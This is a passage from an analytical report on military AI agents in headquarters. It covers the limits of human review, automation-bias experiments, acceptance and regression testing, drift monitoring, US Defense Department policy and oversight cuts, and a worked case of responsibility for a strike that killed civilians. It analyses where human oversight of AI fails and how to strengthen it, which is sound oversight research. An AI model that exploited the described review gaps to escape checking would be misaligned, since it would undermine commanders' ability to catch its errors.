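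Deciding task by task still makes sense, because an agent's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), an opinion essay that urges commanders to treat agents as subordinates, gives an example from METR's published results. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The board therefore can't assume that an agent that has handled a difficult intrusion is safe to leave alone with a simple file transfer.

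This makes the board's job slow. If the command had 12 agent roles with 20 tasks each, and the board spent half an hour on every task, it would need 120 hours, or three working weeks. The board should also repeat at least the riskier decisions whenever the command changes the underlying model.

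## What human review catches and misses

A headquarters can keep a person *in the loop*, where they must approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, or *on the loop*, where they watch and can intervene. The difference matters most when that person is busy or asleep, because an in-the-loop system waits for approval while an on-the-loop system carries on.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system has two modes, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. An AI agent that requests fuel for a brigade could have the same two modes. If the supply officer slept for four hours, the agent would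 request no tankers in semi-automatic mode, and in automatic mode it would send every request without review.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct an AI agent, a reviewer needs time, information that doesn't come from the agent, the skill to judge its output and the authority to reject it. Each can gradually be lost even when the reviewer's official duties stay the same.

When a platform combines every source, officers can easily end up with nothing else to check it against. If an officer doubts a label that reads "artillery in orchard" and opens the agent's summary, she may find the same claim reworded. She needs the drone video, but whether she can open it from that screen depends on how the developers designed the platform. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed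 once a system is in service. This is somewhat overstated, since a headquarters can still add reviewers or extend a deadline, but it can't easily recover evidence that the platform never stored.

Skills fade when people stop using them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation has made flying much safer but has given pilots less practice flying by hand. On Air France Flight 447, inconsistent speed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the crew then stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall despite the warnings. Staff officers who only edit an agent's plans could similarly lose the ability to make their own. Joey Gagnard warns in his Cipher Brief column, *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, that planning at the click of a button could weaken critical analysis in future leaders. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled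 Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, discuss a similar fear about moral judgement, which some philosophers consider a skill that needs practice.

No published study seems to have measured skill loss in planning staffs. The nearest evidence comes from office work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who got fluent help from AI felt they understood a lot but learned the least. This makes skill loss in planning staffs plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly a staff would lose its skill or how much practice would preserve it.

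Officers can lose the authority to overrule an AI in practice, even if the rules don't change. Gagnard asks what happens when a commander ignores the AI and then loses a battle. Punishing that commander would teach others to obey the software. Even without punishment, officers have a reason to approve, because one who refuses a correct recommendation takes all the blame, while one who approves a wrong recommendation can put some of it on the software. Small details of the software matter too, since a busy reviewer will probably refuse less often if approval takes one click and refusal requires a ten-minute form.

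### Fourteen minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign, and keeps ten reviewers on duty throughout:

10 reviewers × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 14,400 person-minutes

14,400 / 1,000 targets = **14.4 person-minutes per target**

If two reviewers must agree on each target, each has only 7.2 minutes to review it. This figure is illustrative because the real staffing is not public. Staff could also have checked some of the Iranian targets before the campaign.

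The illustration is also optimistic about staffing and timing. Keeping ten people on duty at all times takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts, and the calculation allows no time for meals or handovers. It also spreads the targets evenly across the day. If 400 arrive in the three hours before a deadline, reviewers have 4.5 person-minutes for each. That may be enough to look at the latest image and check its date, but not to find out whether two reports came from the same farmer. To spend an hour on each of the 1,000 targets, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers on duty at all times.

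Giving reviewers more time doesn't stop them from approving doubtful targets if the standard for approval is too low. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say those reports were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

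Checking targets one by one also doesn't address how many a force should strike. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds as many in two days, at 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have held back partly because they couldn't process every target. Reviewers could therefore judge every target correctly and still approve far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and notes that whether states would be more restrained without the software is still an open question.

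### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the machine didn't mention (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile and had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and randomized whether the advice was right.

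People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people rely on AI more, though the differences are modest. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time.

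In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which looking carefully at the picture could settle the question. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

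This is decent evidence that the cadets were less easily misled, but not that their training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers, they did much better than the public in practice rounds, and they took the test three years later, after AI had become far more familiar.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But they counted a trial as a rejection whenever the person didn't change their answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The real rejection rate may be much lower.

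Cadets changed their answers about twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing, although both kinds of adviser were equally accurate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as well-calibrated trust, but it would be well calibrated only if the claim about testing were true. A headquarters may also find a vendor's claims about testing hard to check.

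Experiments with more realistic military tasks have also found little automation bias. *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. However, this result concerns willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and a reviewer who distrusts all machine recommendations may reject both.

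Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer trainees watch short videos and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some videos had correct AI labels on the objects, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference, perhaps because the trainees trusted their own eyes. An officer reviewing a 3,000-word mission analysis can't see the facts directly.

None of these advisers was a language model. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have used one in several planning exercises, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, they sometimes set it aside because of group dynamics or their own expertise. But no published experiment seems to have measured how many errors officers catch in a language model's staff work. The aircraft experiments may also understate the problem, because participants had to answer before seeing the advice,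 while officers in a headquarters often see the agent's draft first.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when software is more accurate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so errors get through 2% of the time. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but reviewers catch only 30% of its errors because they rarely see one, errors get through 1.4% of the time. The new version makes one-fifth as many errors, but the final error rate falls by less than a third.

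### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy trained people very differently to use similar systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire with or without human approval. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for the Patriot, and critics later complained that training relied on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail.

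During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the units misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died. At least some of the incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, with a person confirming the mistaken target. The Army had trained operators to react quickly and trust the system.

The Navy's approach had failed in the opposite way in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

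These cases are good evidence that a human in the loop can approve a machine's mistake or override a correct answer. They are weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because they involve few accidents and very different circumstances. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days of the Iraq war, Patriot units faced nine missile attacks they might have been expected to counter, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had wrongly flagged one sortie in 1,000, operators would have seen 41 false alarms and nine real attacks, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

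The weakest part of a system is sometimes its software rather than its reviewers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames military software accidents largely on how armed forces buy and develop software. In one Patriot accident, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the system for so long without restarting it. Even an attentive operator could hardly have corrected the fault, since only the specialists knew about it.

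### What isn't on the screen

An officer can question any statement in an agent's brief, but can spot an omission, such as a hospital the agent left out, only by reading the sources or already knowing what the brief should include. In *MA-Bench*, even the best model's briefs lacked 41% of the required points.

Omissions are also hard to study. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their experiment couldn't measure them, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. They also cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. A headquarters may therefore investigate a strike on the wrong building more thoroughly than a failure to notice the guns next to it.

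Reviewers can look for omissions by sampling what the agent discarded. Suppose an agent discards 497 detections, five of which are real guns. If someone checks 50 of the discarded detections at random, the chance of finding at least one gun is about 41%. This is a poor way to find every gun, but a week of such checks would probably show the staff that the agent was discarding real targets.

The options on the screen also shape the choice, because an officer who sees three plans will tend to compare them without asking whether a fourth is missing. If the screen shows each weapon's time to impact in large figures and hides the expected civilian harm behind a link, the fastest weapon will look better than it is. A label such as "naval facility" also influences what a reviewer sees in a blurred image.

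A well-written plan can hide a decision that nobody has made. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan, writing in War on the Rocks, found that language models made coherent drafts much quicker to produce. But in the planner's experience, failure usually comes from not setting priorities among competing aims, which a model's synthesis can't do. For example, a draft might call for both a crossing by hour 48 and low losses, and read so smoothly that the commander never realises the two conflict. The staff could require the agent to state what each plan sacrifices, and could add one plan written by a person who hasn't seen the agent's plans.

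### Is approval a formality?

Supporters of these systems argue that fast, well-presented information improves judgement, and that people make many mistakes without it. In the Air Force's third DASH sprint, fewer than half of the human planners' options were viable. Breaking Defense concludes that people do best with familiar tasks and surroundings, while AI can absorb large amounts of new information. The crew of the USS Vincennes would have done better to trust the data from the ship's Aegis combat system. Mimran, an expert on law and military technology who has taken part in Israeli targeting deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that when a system finds a target, a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality.

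Nichols would loosen supervision further. He wants commanders to explain their intent to agents, judge the agents by how they perform when out of contact, and accept the risk themselves. He bases this partly on the dozens of agents he runs in his basement to buy underpriced computer hardware, which is weak evidence about how agents would perform in war.

Critics reply that approval becomes a formality. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that lighten people's work can also encourage them to hand over their judgement. The Patriot incidents fit this concern, as do the anonymous accounts of staff relying too heavily on Maven before the Minab school strike. The problem also exists outside war and without AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point to the British Post Office, whose accounting software led to the wrongful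 prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the software was faulty.

The experiments make it unlikely that soldiers defer to machines by nature. But each person in the aircraft and video experiments judged only ten or twelve short cases, so the results are little evidence of how well an officer would review the 600th target of the night. The critics' strongest cases involve time pressure, poor training or a default that favours the machine, and a headquarters in a major war could easily have all three.

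A trial with working staffs could largely settle the dispute. It would compare staffs without software, software alone and staffs with software, over shifts of realistic length. The organisers would plant false statements and omissions, then count how many each group caught and how much correct work it rejected. About 80 independent errors per group would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%. If staffs with software made fewer mistakes than either alternative, even in their tenth hour, the supporters would have a strong case. If these staffs caught hardly any of the planted errors, human approval would not be an effective check on the software.

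Records from real operations would be less conclusive. If reviewers reject only 1% of recommendations, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking them carefully. Someone would have to recheck a random sample of the approved recommendations to find out which.

### Keeping reviewers able to disagree

The best-supported of the common safeguards is having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they must decide first, although that research was not about military staffs. It also notes that explanations can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone.

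A planning staff often has time to decide before seeing the AI's answer. The Modern War Institute describes a brigade staff whose lead planner talked through the whole defensive plan for 20 minutes while other officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The staff had made the plan themselves, so they could notice if the draft left something out. Deciding first is much harder with 14.4 minutes per target, but reviewers could do it for a random tenth of targets. The main risk of deciding first is that people become attached to their own answer and reject good advice.

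Inserting known errors shows whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 48% to 85%, so a headquarters would need several rounds to get a useful figure. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a missing hospital, or reviewers will learn to check only what is on the page. There seems to be no published trial of this in a headquarters. An article in JUSTICE recommends a related measure, simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system behaves abnormally. It recommends these alongside procedural safeguards like those it says the Israeli military uses.

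Planting errors to test reviewers is fairly safe in a mission analysis, where someone can correct the text before the commander sees it. It is dangerous in a live strike list, because a reviewer who misses a false target approves a strike that only other software can stop. Tests of targeting staff should therefore use a separate copy of the system that can't send orders.

Reviewing high-consequence targets more slowly makes better use of limited time. If 100 of the 1,000 targets get an hour each, they take 6,000 of the 14,400 person-minutes. The other 900 still get about nine minutes each, which seems reasonable. Choosing the right 100 is difficult. A program that relied on the database would have put the Minab school among the ordinary military targets. The Israeli experiment suggests that people are already more cautious when they expect many civilian deaths, so the most dangerous mistakes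 may be in files that look routine. A better method would be to select targets by the age of the last observation and by signs of civilians in recent images, and to add a few at random.

Rehearsing without the software preserves the staff's skills and prepares them for a jammed link or a shutdown. A 12-hour exercise for 30 people, four times a year, would take 1,440 person-hours. That is a lot of time, but probably worth it, because a staff that can't plan by hand can't take over from the software or judge its work properly. Gagnard expects AI simulations to threaten the Army's combat training centres. If they do, staffs could lose one of the main places to practise.

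Staff working by hand can't match the software's full output. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, as in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the same 20 might manage only about 1% of that work without it. They should rehearse choosing the few most important targets and tasks, using a recent printed copy of the plan, and the commander should decide beforehand which work will stop.

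## Testing before and after a system is fielded

When an agent makes fewer errors, its users rely less on a tired reviewer to notice them. Armed forces traditionally find out how often new equipment fails by running an acceptance test, a set of trials it must pass before units receive it. This suits a machine whose design stays the same. If a bridging truck carries its rated load in trials, other trucks of the same design should still carry it a year later, apart from wear that mechanics know how to check.

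An agent's behaviour can change after it has been tested, because it depends on the agent's model, prompt (the standing instructions it reads on every turn), tools and data. Suppose the terrain database switches from metres to feet. At the river crossing, the engineer's agent reads a width of 279 feet as 279 metres and reports that the bridging company can't span the river, which is really 85 metres wide. Nobody has changed the agent itself, so its test certificate still looks valid.

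The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts continuous monitoring as one of four phases in an AI system's life, along with design, development and deployment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also mentions the concern that a model's performance may degrade over time. Some agencies buy AI as a service, and the vendor supplies the outputs continuously. The model might then change without any action by the headquarters.

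### What a clean test proves

Testers first have to define a failure, such as leaving a protected hospital out of a brief. If the agent fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, there must be enough trials to push this chance down to 5%. For limits of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000:

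0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, so about **300** clean trials

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.050, so about **3,000** clean trials

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need about 473 trials for the 1-in-100 claim. If they find a failure and fix it, they have changed the agent, so they should start counting again.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, the trials resemble real use, and the system stays the same throughout. Testers can easily overestimate independence. A team with ten planning packets could run each one 30 times and get 300 clean results. But if failures depend entirely on the packet, the team has in effect run ten trials, which rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Writing more packets would be better than repeating the existing ones.

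GAO advises that test data should be large enough and representative. Suppose a program that labels drone images never fails in clear weather but fails on 10% of images in fog. If 5% of the test images show fog, its failure rate in testing is 0.5%. In a month when 40% of images show fog, the same software fails on 4% of images, eight times the test rate.

### Replacing the model inside a working platform

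A platform can switch language models while keeping the same screens, tools and data. Maven faces such a switch because its language tools have run on Claude, which the government has told agencies to stop using. The old model's 300 trials without a failure don't establish how reliable the system will be with a new model. The new model needs its own trials even if it scores higher on public benchmarks, because a stronger model can fail at tasks an older one could do.

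A new model can also have the same failure rate as the one it replaces but fail on different cases. Suppose both are tested on the same 300 cases and each fails 6. If those are not the same 6, the new model fails cases that the old one passed, so testers need to compare the results case by case.

Testers need many trials to notice that a new model is worse than the old one. If the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one 4%, they need roughly 1,100 separate trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 of each, they would probably miss it, even though staff would have twice as many errors to catch.

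Smaller changes need tests too. If the vendor updates the model six times a year, programmers change a tool every month and officers edit the prompt every week, the agent changes 70 times a year. Running 300 trials after each change would take 21,000 trials a year. If each trial takes an hour to grade, the grading would occupy more than ten people full time. A headquarters would have to automate most of the testing and save its officers' time for the biggest changes, such as a new model.

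### The rules that favour speed

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a primary criterion for buying models. The Pentagon must be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but it does not have to deploy every new model. However, the AI office must also rank projects by "speed and impact", which gives project leaders a good reason to treat 30 days as the target.

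Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and security authorisations. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, including tests required only by the department's own policy.

The strategy's measures of success include how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect the mission. None is explicitly an error rate, though a sensible measure of mission effect would include errors. Which projects get more money will depend mainly on use and mission effect.

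President Trump added a second set of instructions on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but sets no number of days. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders testing to ensure that they are. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, had until 3 October to submit standard test methods for review. A plan for a national security AI test range was due a month earlier, though building the range depends on funding.

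The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would be an improvement if agencies enforce it, because testers can't retest after a change they haven't heard about. But somebody will still have to decide which changes count as material. A vendor might consider a new content filter minor when headquarters staff consider it material because it cuts off their briefs mid-sentence.

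### Should the staff test first or field first?

The department argues that military AI is a race in which delay is dangerous. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model behaves differently from how its users intend. He wants operators to try new tools in the field and report back within days, and developers to update those tools faster than an enemy can adapt. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

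This is a stronger argument than it may sound, because keeping an old model also causes errors. Suppose a staff gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month, and the current model fails on 4% of them. A new model will probably fail on only 2%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has an unknown fault and will fail on 10%. The expected number of failures over six months is:

| Approach | Expected failures |
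|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 240 |
| Field the new one at once and never check it | 168 |
| Test it for two weeks, then use the better model | 141 |
| Field it at once and notice within two weeks if it is worse | 135 |

On these numbers, even careless fielding beats keeping the old model, and fielding at once with close monitoring is slightly better than testing first. The result depends mostly on whether the staff would notice a bad model within two weeks. They probably would if the model routed ships across land, but might not if it left out hospitals. The table also counts all failures equally, though a wrong fuel estimate is much less serious than a strike on a school. So it makes sense to field a tool for routine summaries quickly and to test a targeting tool first.

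Kane and Chaudhry, two of the critics, accept that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but argue that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They consider "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for models that do many tasks and constantly change. They also think rushed evaluation can defeat the purpose of moving fast, because operators learn to distrust a model with unknown faults and stop using it. That is plausible, but operators might instead trust such a model too much, which may be the bigger danger.

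Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated in roughly 27% to 85% of short factual answers, but it reveals little about today's models or about agents that can look facts up. They also attribute the one-month deployment deadline to the June memorandum, but it comes from the January strategy. Their complaint that the memorandum doesn't fund assurance or name an office to run it is mostly fair. It assigns the writing of test methods but not the testing of each new model.

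Other critics see the safeguards as mostly words. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights and privacy law. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Both judgements concern the memorandum's priorities and are not evidence of how well agencies test.

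Thirty days may be enough for a useful test if there are enough testers. At an hour of grading per trial, 300 trials would take two people most of a working month, and 3,000 would take about 17 people. Tests of different models would also overlap. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If those vendors released 24 models a year between them, the testers would usually be testing two at once.

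### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon already had an independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of major new weapons and reports on whether they work. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&amp;E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste, explains that operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. For a planning agent, that would mean testing it with tired officers and a jammed communications link instead of clean inputs and a fast connection.

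Hegseth cut the office in May 2025 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

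Accounts of the size of the cut differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) compares the new total with the 94 people who worked there, a cut of about half. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 30 of the 126 authorised civilian posts remained, a cut of about three-quarters. Neither figure includes the contractors, who according to POGO had traditionally filled gaps in the staff's expertise. Hegseth ended their support within seven days.

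The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Some had finished testing or merged, and the Pentagon had cancelled others, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 weapons lost a test they needed. The work per person still seems to have grown, from about 2.8 programmes per staff member before the staff cut to 3.8 after it, not counting the lost contractors.

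GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening.

The office's effect on headquarters agents is harder to judge. It must oversee major programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that it or the defence secretary designates. A new model inside an existing platform might not qualify, and an agent that a captain builds in an afternoon almost certainly wouldn't. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster buying route, according to Military Times, and its staff warned that the armed services could use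 such routes to avoid legally required tests.

Outsiders can also now see less of the office's work. By August 2026 it had taken its reports off its public website, and readers now need a department identity card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, because an agent can infer a lot from separate harmless records. But the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, and two members of Congress have demanded an explanation. A public version could omit the exact weaknesses and still state whether a system passed.

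### What GAO found about AI oversight

GAO examined the department's AI work more directly in its 14 October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO assessed how well the department was following its own approach to trustworthy systems, called Responsible AI. The approach includes six tenets from 2021, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 actions assigned to particular offices.

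Military Times reports that 29 of the plan's 64 actions (45%) were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years on. However, the actions vary greatly in importance. One of the first that the department finished was appointing people to lead the others.

The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in operations, which may well be a good sign, since it means they had looked. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.

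Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. These projects may still be monitored, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring is much easier to plan before deployment, because the developers have to decide what the software will record. If it doesn't save the model version and the data behind each answer, nobody can recover them later.

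Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with about 10% to 60% of all projects having the problem. GAO did not pick them at random, so the survey is decent evidence that the problem exists but can't reliably show how common it is.

Staffing is a clearer problem. By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division, which supports this work across the department, had filled three of its ten authorised posts. That is one person for every 126 reported projects, and a full team would have one for every 38. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was restructuring. A council where different parts of the department discuss these issues stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told GAO they had run into problems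 during that time that more cooperation could have eased.

The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. The AI office's name change in November doesn't affect its programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

According to GAO, the AI office, which includes the Responsible AI Division, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. Under the January strategy, the same official runs the Barrier Removal Board. One person therefore oversees both the people who promote testing and the board that can waive it. This might make disputes easier to settle, but it also means that a tester who objects to a waiver has to challenge the official in charge of their own office.

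### What continuous testing would need

Testers recheck a system after a change mainly with regression tests, a fixed set of cases with known answers that the software must still get right. The brigade's set might include the order with the hospital in an annex and the river survey that predates the floods. A program can check many of the answers, for instance by searching the brief for the hospital. If each case takes ten minutes and ten run at once, 300 cases take five hours, so testers could run them overnight after any change to the prompt, tools or model.

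A fixed set of 300 test cases becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. They may adjust the agent until it passes those cases without improving it on others, and a vendor may train its next model on them. Testers can keep some cases secret and keep adding new ones. They also need people to judge what a program can't, such as whether a course of action makes tactical sense.

Errors from the field are probably the best source of new test cases. An officer who finds an error should be able to report it with a click, and the software should attach the model version, the prompt, the records the agent read and its answer. Otherwise the developers may not be able to reproduce it. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting malfunctions and recovering from them, but its public text doesn't assign anyone to do it.

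Reports will always undercount errors. If officers notice 30% of an agent's errors and report half of those, six reports mean the agent made about 40 errors. Reports could fall because the agent has improved or because people have given up reporting. Many of the unreported errors will probably be omissions. Reports from one unit help others only if someone collects them. In its April study, GAO found that the Defense Department wasn't systematically collecting even the lessons from buying AI, because its policies didn't require it. The department agreed to change this.

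Staff have to check random samples to find errors that nobody reports. These checks also reveal *drift*, a gradual change in a system's performance as its data or surroundings change, as with the foggy images. Suppose an officer checks 50 of an agent's outputs every week and raises an alarm if four or more are wrong. If the normal failure rate is 2%, the officer will raise about one false alarm a year. If the rate triples to 6%, it will take nearly three weeks on average for the officer to raise the alarm.

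A three-week delay is tolerable in peacetime, but it is more than half of the first 38 days of the Iran campaign. Checking 50 outputs a day would cut the delay to about three days. At 15 minutes each, however, the checks would take more than 12 hours of an officer's time every day, when the staff is busiest. Software can partly solve this by tracking simple signs, such as foggy images, empty fields in incoming reports or how often officers reject the agent's drafts. These signs show that something has changed, but not whether the agent's answers have become worse.

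Somebody other than the developer and the programme's managers should run at least some of these tests, because vendors want to sell the system and the department judges the managers partly on speed. The test range in the June memorandum could give independent evaluators a place to try new models on classified data, if Congress pays for it. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. On that view, independent testing serves the department's aims.

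Evaluators would also need the power to delay a release, at least for software that affects targeting. In September 2026, three senators wrote to the administration that they were increasingly concerned agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Congress could require independent retesting by law whenever a targeting system gets a new model. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive that requirement, but the law would have to fund enough testers to finish in time. Otherwise, units could be left with an older and less accurate model.

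## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes contribute to a strike that kills civilians, and several people and companies will have contributed too. Suppose the brigade at the river crossing attacked a grain store in a village on the far bank, where drone video showed soldiers unloading ammunition. That morning, a patrol had passed on a resident's claim that about 40 people were sheltering in the cellar, and marked it "not confirmed". An agent condensed the target file to 100 words and left out the warning. A captain spent nine minutes on the summary and recommended the strike, the brigade commander approved it, and the missile killed 31 civilians.

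The agent left out the warning because of a routine change to its instructions. Two weeks earlier, officers had complained that its summaries were too long, so the brigade's data team told it to omit unconfirmed reports from a single source. The team had false sightings of enemy guns in mind, but the instruction also covered warnings about civilians.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
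|---|---|---|
| Brigade commander | The summary, and how rushed the reviews were | Whether to strike, and how long reviewers had |
| Reviewing captain | The summary, with a link to the full file | Whether to open the file or ask for another drone flight |
| Data team | The new instruction, which it had tried on twelve files about guns | The agent's prompt |
| Platform company | That its approval screen hid patrols' remarks behind a link | The screen, the default settings and the logs |
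| Model developer | That its models often leave points out, but nothing about this brigade | The model's training and updates |
| State | The patrol's warning and the new instruction, in different offices | Rules, staffing, purchases and the pace of the campaign |

### The rules on attacks

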